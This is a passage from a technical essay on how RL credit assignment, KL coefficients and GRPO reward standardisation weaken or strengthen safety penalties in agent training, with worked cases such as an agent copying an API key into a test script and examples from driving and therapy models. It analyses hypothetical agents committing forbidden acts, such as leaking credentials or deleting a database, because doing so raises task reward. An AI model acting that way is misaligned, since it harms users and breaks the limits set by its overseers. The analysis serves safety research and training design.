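Turn-PPO worked best with λ = 0.9 and a discount of 0.99 per turn. Li and colleagues report that token-level PPO needs both set to 1, because even a tiny reduction makes early tokens "effectively invisible" and training diverges. Yuan and colleagues found that lower settings worked better, but only with a value model they had trained in advance. If the token-level runs in the table had no decay, as Li and colleagues' report suggests, Turn-PPO's advantage must come from something else, such as more accurate turn-level value predictions.

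*Multiscale Policy Optimization* computes an advantage for each turn with λ = 0.8, then adjusts the advantages of individual tokens with λ = 0.95 without changing the turn's average. It starts from turns because the value model's predictions changed mostly between turns. In 2,048 trajectories of a search agent, differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variance in these predictions within a trajectory.

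On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult searches, a 4-billion-parameter agent scored 48.1% with this method and 40.9% with PPO. Without the adjustment inside turns, it scored 41.8%, so turn-level credit alone accounts for little of the gain. Raising λ from 0.8 to 0.85 per turn gave 46.4%, and lowering it to 0.6 gave 47.5%. Each setting had a single run, so these small differences could be due to chance.

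Applying λ once per turn instead of once per token slows the decay but doesn't remove it. At λ = 0.8, a penalty on the final turn has a weight of 0.014 at the first turn of a 20-turn run, and 0.00002 at the first turn of a 50-turn run.

### A copied credential

Suppose a coding agent writes 12,000 tokens in 24 turns of 500. At the end of turn 8, it copies an API key from a configuration file into a test script. A scan of the final commit finds the key 8,000 tokens later, and the trainer subtracts a penalty of c = 1. The table covers the case where the value model does not predict this penalty. The last column gives the average KL penalty, based on the running example's KL, before the trainer subtracts any baseline.

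| Method | Penalty on the copying | KL charge on the copying and what follows |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level GAE, λ = 0.95 | practically 0 | 0.002 |
| Turn-level GAE, λ = 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Turn-level GAE, λ = 0.9 and discount 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| GAE with λ = 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| One advantage for the whole trajectory | 1 | 1.2, including earlier tokens |

Turn-level GAE carries back part of the safety penalty, but it also carries back over a hundred times as much KL as token-level GAE does. Neither turn-level study examined this trade-off. *Multiscale Policy Optimization* does not include KL penalties in the reward, and *Turn-PPO* leaves out the KL term.

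Suppose the key raises the agent's chance of passing by 0.3. The value model has learned from thousands of passes and failures but very few recorded leaks, so its prediction rises by 0.3 when the agent copies the key, with no offsetting drop for the penalty. With token-level GAE at λ = 0.95, the copying gets a positive advantage, although it lowers the total reward by 0.7 on average. If the reference model copies the key in 1% of attempts and β = 0.05, the odds formula for a single decision gives a copying rate of 80%, compared with less than 1 in 100 million if the value model were accurate. The rate would probably not reach 80% in training, because leaks would become common and the value model would learn to predict the penalty.

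The developer can avoid much of this problem by moving the penalty. The scan identifies the key, so the trainer can find where in the transcript the agent first wrote it and subtract c there, much as Li and Shi penalize individual actions. It is harder to penalize the earlier decision to use the key. If the agent made that decision 300 tokens before copying the key, token-level GAE at 0.95 still gives the decision only about one five-millionth of the penalty, unless the value model's prediction fell when the agent made it.

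The experiments with TPPO, Turn-PPO and Multiscale Policy Optimization measured task reward, with no penalty for forbidden acts. Newer work also focuses on task reward. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces the final reward to the steps that mattered, using information from after the attempt and no value model. *Self-Credit* (2026) trains agents on a reward of 0 or 1 for the final answer. No published test of these methods seems to include a safety penalty. A test with one could place a key in the agent's files and vary the number of turns between the agent copying the key and the scan. The developer would measure how far the value model's prediction falls when the agent copies the key, and how often the trained agent still copies it.

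## How reward scaling changes the balance

The effect of a safety penalty of c = 1 depends on the sizes of β and the task reward. Trainers often rescale rewards, sometimes by a different factor for each prompt.

Multiplying the task reward, c and β by the same positive number multiplies the whole objective J by that number, so the best policy stays the same. That policy depends only on the ratios of c to β and of c to g. For example, a developer with c = 1, β = 0.05 and a reward of 1 for passing is solving the same problem as one with c = 100, β = 5 and a reward of 100. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) use the fact that the optimal policy depends on the reward and β only through their ratio in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*.

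The common scale can still affect training before it reaches the optimum. With plain gradient descent, the steps in the second setup are 100 times as large. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels the difference.

### Raising c, lowering β or rescaling rewards

The table applies the odds formula to two violations that the reference model commits in 1% of attempts each. One has a gain of 0.2. The other turns a certain failure into a pass, so its gain is 1. At first, β = 0.25 and c = 0.5. The last column is for a task with no opportunity for a violation, which the reference model passes 20% of the time.

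| Change | Violation rate, g = 0.2 | Violation rate, g = 1 | Pass rate on the clean task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30% | 6.9% | 93% |
| Double c | 0.04% | 1.0% | 93% |
| Halve β | 0.09% | 36% | 99.9% |
| Double every reward, including c | 0.09% | 36% | 99.9% |
| Halve the task reward only | 0.20% | 1.0% | 65% |

Doubling the safety penalty c affects only the violations, whereas halving the KL coefficient β makes the more tempting violation five times as common. Doubling every reward, including the penalty, has the same effect as halving β. A developer can do this by accident if they raise the reward for a pass from 1 to 2 and double c to match, but forget to double β.

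Halving only the task reward makes the safety penalty c larger relative to g, the reward gained from the tempting violation, so that violation becomes rare. The ratio of c to the KL coefficient β stays the same, but the KL term is now larger relative to the task reward, so the agent learns less. Doubling both c and β would give the same policy as halving the task reward.

With a KL term, no finite c removes violations completely if the reference model sometimes commits them, because exp(−c/β) never reaches zero. Without a KL term, a finite penalty can be enough. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, model an agent that can ask for help at each step and a human who can choose to oversee it, with a small cost for each. Suppose that every policy that is not perfectly safe has at least a probability η of a violation. They prove that the best policy is then perfectly safe if

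penalty > (cost of asking + cost of overseeing) / ((1 − γ)·η),

where γ is the factor by which each step discounts later rewards. The costs add up over the task, so the sufficient penalty grows with the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). With costs of 0.1 each, γ = 0.99 and η = 0.5, it is 40.

The condition on η is hard to meet for a language model because it samples its actions, so its probability of a violation can be arbitrarily small. The proof also leaves out the discount on late violations. At γ = 0.99, a penalty at step 200 has 13% of its undiscounted weight, so it would have to be about 7.5 times as large for the same argument to hold.

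### One violator in a group of eight

GRPO's group standardisation can make the developer's choice of the safety penalty c irrelevant, for example when eight rollouts earn the same task reward, one of them commits a safety violation, and the KL term is in the loss.

1. Subtracting c from the violator's reward lowers the group mean by c/8.
2. The violator is then 7c/8 below the mean, and each of the others is c/8 above it.
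3. The average squared deviation is (49 + 7)·c²/(64 × 8) = 7c²/64, so the standard deviation is √7·c/8, or about 0.33c.
4. Dividing by it gives the violator an advantage of −√7, about −2.65, and each of the others +0.38.

The penalty c cancels. A minor breach with c = 0.1 and a deleted database with c = 10 both produce an advantage of −2.65. (Some trainers divide by seven instead of eight when they average the squared deviations, which gives −2.47.)

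The KL term in the loss is not divided by the group's standard deviation, so the developer no longer controls the ratio of the safety penalty c to the KL coefficient β. When violations are rare and nothing else varies within a group of eight, the average update is the one that a penalty of 2.65 would give without standardisation, whatever the value of c. This figure rises with group size. A single violator gets an advantage of −1.73 in a group of four and −7.94 in a group of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*.

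If task rewards also vary, c matters again, but raising it weakens the task reward. In the next table, four of eight rollouts pass, and one of those four passes by committing a violation.

| c | Advantage of the violating pass | Advantage of a clean pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.13 | +1.21 | −0.94 |
| 1 | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 2 | −1.89 | +1.13 | −0.38 |
| 10 | −2.62 | +0.56 | +0.24 |

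Raising the penalty c from 1 to 10 makes the push against the violation only about three times as strong. It also shrinks the advantage gap between a clean pass and a failure from 2.07 to 0.32 and gives failures a positive advantage. Without division by the standard deviation, this gap would be 1 at every c, and the violator's advantage at c = 10 would be −8.25.

Li and Shi's recipe normalises the task reward and the rule-based signal separately, so a large penalty cannot dominate the task reward. But if it divides each by its standard deviation and weights them equally, the ratio of c to g depends on how common passes and violations are. When half the group passes and one rollout in eight violates, passing adds 2 and violating subtracts 3.02, so cheating to pass is a net loss. When one in eight passes and half violate, the figures are reversed and cheating is a net gain.

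### How trajectory length enters through the division

With KL in the reward, differences in KL between rollouts add to the standard deviation. If s is the spread in the KL charge, the violator's average advantage is approximately

−(7/8)·c / √(7c²/64 + 7s²/8).

The table uses the spreads from the running example, with c = 1. The last column gives the c that would keep the advantage at its 500-token value.

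| Tokens (T) | Spread in KL charge (s) | Violator's average advantage | c needed to restore −2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.07 | −2.6 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.32 | −2.0 | 4.5 |
| 50,000 | 0.71 | −1.2 | 10 |

The violator's advantage shrinks by more than half as trajectories lengthen, even though c and β stay the same. These figures assume that the log-ratios of different tokens are independent. If the average per-token KL also differs between rollouts by 20%, the advantage at 50,000 tokens is only about −0.7.

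Dividing by the group's standard deviation scales the KL differences and c by the same factor, so the balance between them within a group stays the same. The division matters when a batch mixes tasks of different lengths. It gives every group advantages of roughly the same overall size, but KL noise makes up more of that size in a long-task group. A violation on a 50,000-token task therefore has less than half as much effect on the shared weights as the same violation on a 500-token task. Without the division, the violator's advantage would average −0.875 at both lengths, though the noise around it would still grow with length.

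### Rare collisions in a driving model

The clearest evidence that standardisation can harm safety comes from self-driving cars. *Plan-R1* (Tang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) treats a planned drive as a sequence of half-second motion tokens. It first trains a small transformer to predict human driving, then improves it with GRPO, using groups of four drives and a KL term in the loss.

The reward is a weighted score for comfort, speed, progress and time to collision, multiplied by zero if the car hits something or leaves the drivable area, which should put safety first. But after the initial training, nearly 80% of groups contained no safety violation, so their rewards differed only in factors such as comfort. Standardisation enlarged those small differences until they were comparable to the difference between a crash and a safe drive.

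Tang and colleagues derive the variance of an unsafe group. If a fraction α of its rewards are zero and the rest have mean m and variance v, the total variance is

(1 − α)·v + α·(1 − α)·m².

The paper proves that the unsafe group's reward variance exceeds v, the variance among the safe rewards, when α is below 0.3 and m is above 0.8, conditions that matched its model. With α = 0.1, m = 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.05 among the safe rewards, the unsafe group's standard deviation is 0.27. A given difference in reward then counts about 5.5 times as much in a safe group as in an unsafe one.

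Their remedy is to subtract the mean but divide by the same constant in every group. Dr. GRPO, an earlier variant for language models on which they build, drops the division altogether. In the driving model, that would let the KL term dominate. Rewards between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5, so standardisation at least doubles them, and the usual β has been adjusted to rewards of that size. Tang and colleagues therefore divide by 0.1, which multiplies the centred rewards by ten. By the scale invariance above, their β of 0.1 then acts like 0.01 on the original rewards. (An appendix claims that a larger constant strengthens the reward signal, but the constant is a divisor, so it weakens it.)

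They tested the models on simulated 15-second drives, with scores out of 100.

| Score | Before reinforcement learning | Standard GRPO | Fixed scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | 94.8 | 93.9 | 97.3 |
| Time to collision | 90.0 | 91.6 | 95.0 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 94.6 | 96.9 | 97.3 |
| Keeping to the speed limit | 96.6 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| Progress | 91.6 | 94.1 | 91.9 |

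Standard GRPO made the car faster and more law-abiding but slightly worse at avoiding collisions, even though a collision cancelled the whole reward. Fixed scaling reversed the decline in collision avoidance but eliminated most of the gain in progress. The share of training groups with a violation also fell from 6.7% to 4.7%.

The new scaling removes the bias against unsafe groups, but it also changes the strength of the KL term relative to the reward, so the comparison tests both changes at once. The reported test of different β values covers only the new method. The model had about 5 million parameters, and a 15-second drive is only 30 tokens long, so the experiment shows a problem with standardisation, not length.

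Standardisation can weaken or strengthen a safety penalty. It gives all groups a similar spread of rewards, so it shrinks a penalty that is large compared with the usual spread and enlarges one that is small. In the driving model, a violation removed the whole reward while comfort scores barely varied, so standardisation shrank the penalty. If an agent's task reward is 0 or 1 and its penalty is 0.1, standardisation enlarges the penalty.

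### Should KL go through the same division?

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, argue that a trainer should never add KL to a reward that it will standardise. With a task reward of 0 or 1 and a success rate of p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). They prove that, for very large groups, the standardised update follows the gradient of 2·arcsin(√p) and not of p itself. The derivative of that function is

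1/√(p(1 − p)),

so standardisation multiplies the reward's gradient by this gain. The gain is 2 at a success rate of 50%, 3.3 at 10% and about 10 at 1% or 99%.

If the KL estimate is part of the reward, dividing by the group's standard deviation also multiplies the KL term by the gain, which is one over that standard deviation. This gives the term more weight than it has in the objective that GRPO implicitly optimizes, 2·arcsin(√p) − β·KL, where p is the success rate. Ignoring KL differences, which enlarge the standard deviation, a β of 0.05 acts like 0.1 on a task with a 50% success rate and like 0.5 on one with a 1% rate. The effect is smaller in groups of eight, because a group with both successes and failures has a standard deviation of at least 0.33, which limits the gain to 3.02.

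Whether this is an error depends on the objective the developer wants. Under J, which is linear in reward, one unit of reward should offset 1/β nats on every prompt. Dividing the combined reward by a single number preserves that ratio within each prompt. Dividing only the task reward changes it, so β = 0.05 has the effect of 0.025 at a success rate of 50% and 0.005 at 1%. The proof shows that the two placements optimise different objectives, but not that a developer should prefer the arcsine objective.

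Yao and colleagues standardise only the task reward, then subtract, for each token, β times the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end. This gives the KL gradient that includes later divergence, which Tang and Munos found missing from GRPO. It also means that a KL sum that grows with trajectory length is again weighed against a fixed penalty. In a 50,000-token trajectory of the running example, the first token's KL sum averages 5 reward units, while a single violator's advantage in a group of eight is at most 2.65 in magnitude, however large c is. Subtracting a baseline from the KL sum would remove its average but leave its spread of 0.71.

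In the main large-model setting, the method raised the chance of solving a maths problem at least once in 16 attempts, compared with the usual practice of putting the KL in the loss. Yao and colleagues also report that training collapsed when the KL was added to the reward before standardisation. Shah and colleagues put the KL in the same place, and their training was stable with a baseline that only subtracted the mean of the other rewards. This fits the idea that dividing by the standard deviation causes the collapse, but the two studies differ in other ways, and neither included a safety penalty.

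### Changing β from prompt to prompt

Standardising only the task reward has the same effect as giving each prompt its own β, equal to the original β times the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Other methods vary β deliberately.

Matrenok and colleagues want a model to keep a variety of solutions, so they study training for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a reward of 0 or 1, they prove that the optimal policy is the one that ordinary training would reach with

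β for the prompt = β / (k·(1 − p*)^(k − 1)),

where p* is the optimal policy's success rate. Easy tasks get a stronger KL penalty and hard ones a weaker one. A trainer can instead keep β fixed and multiply the reward by k·(1 − p*)^(k − 1), and the two versions lead to the same policy.

Adding a safety penalty breaks that equivalence. Suppose k = 4, β = 0.05, c = 1 and the task is easy, with p* at 90%, so that the multiplier is 0.004. Dividing β by the multiplier raises it to 12.5. The ratio of c to β then falls from 20 to 0.08, so the penalty lowers the odds of a violation that gains no task reward by only 8%. Multiplying only the task reward keeps the ratio at 20 and makes c far larger than any possible gain in task reward. A developer who adapts training to task difficulty should therefore rescale the task reward and leave c and β unchanged, or the agent will get almost no safety training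 on the tasks it finds easy.

In *GuirlVG*, Kang, Lei and colleagues (2025) varied β from one response to the next. They trained a vision-language model to find buttons and other elements in screenshots, and multiplied each response's KL penalty by the ratio of that response's reward to the maximum reward. They reasoned that high-reward responses are the most likely to cause over-optimisation. Accuracy was 85.6% with a constant β of 0.0001 and 87.4% with the adaptive β.

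That gain may be noise. Accuracy was 77.5% with the adaptive version and β = 0.000001, and 84.7% with no KL term. A penalty that small should have almost no effect, so the seven-point difference probably reflects variation between runs or unstable training.

For an agent trained with a safety penalty c, this rule would apply the full KL penalty to an undetected violation that earns the full reward, which is where the developer most needs it. A detected violation would get a weaker KL penalty because c lowers its reward. If c exceeds the task reward, the multiplier becomes negative and the trainer rewards the violating response for departing from the reference model. A developer could avoid this by computing the multiplier from the task reward before subtracting c.

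A controller that adjusts β to hold the measured KL near a target, like the one Ziegler and colleagues used, also changes the ratio of c to β during training. If the target is for the total KL over a trajectory and trajectories get longer, the controller will tend to raise β, which weakens the safety penalty relative to the KL penalty even though c stays fixed.

### A small penalty that worked

The safety penalty in *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) was much smaller than the task reward but had a large effect. The team used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to act as a therapist for simulated patients, with four dialogues per patient. A language model rated each dialogue on nine therapeutic skills, each worth up to 1 point. The team subtracted 0.1 for each of four kinds of safety failure, such as ignoring a crisis or giving medical advice. The published objective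 has no KL term.

The skill ratings run from 0 to 6, so one step on one scale is worth 0.17. Ignoring a patient in crisis therefore lowers the model's reward less than a one-step drop in a single skill does. The average rate of safety failures, as judged by the language model, still fell from 0.38 before training to 0.13 after. Without the penalty, the rate was 0.43. Two human clinicians found a smaller improvement, from 0.38 to 0.20.

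The penalty may have been enough because a therapist probably loses few skill points by responding to a crisis. Standardisation may have helped too. In a group of four dialogues with equal skill scores, a single failure gets an advantage of −1.73 whether the penalty is 0.1 or 1. Skill scores usually differ, however, and the penalty's effect then depends on its size relative to their spread. With a standard deviation of 0.5, a penalty of 0.1 shifts the advantage by only about 0.2.

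The human and automatic ratings of the trained model cover only 20 dialogues per condition, so the rates are rough. Every dialogue had at most ten turns, and there was no KL term whose growing sum could outweigh the safety penalty. The result supports the fourth view for short conversations in which safe behaviour gives up little reward.

None of the experiments described here varied trajectory length while holding c and β fixed. Cohen and colleagues came closest when they lengthened the teacher's conversations, but they fixed a total KL budget and used no safety penalty. A direct test could train an agent on short and long versions of the same tasks, with and without group standardisation, keeping c = 1 and β = 0.05. The developer would record the violation rate per turn and each group's standard deviation before the division. If violations per turn rose with length only in the standardised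 runs, the scaling would be the likely cause. If they rose in both, the developer would have to examine the growing KL term or how far back the penalty reaches.
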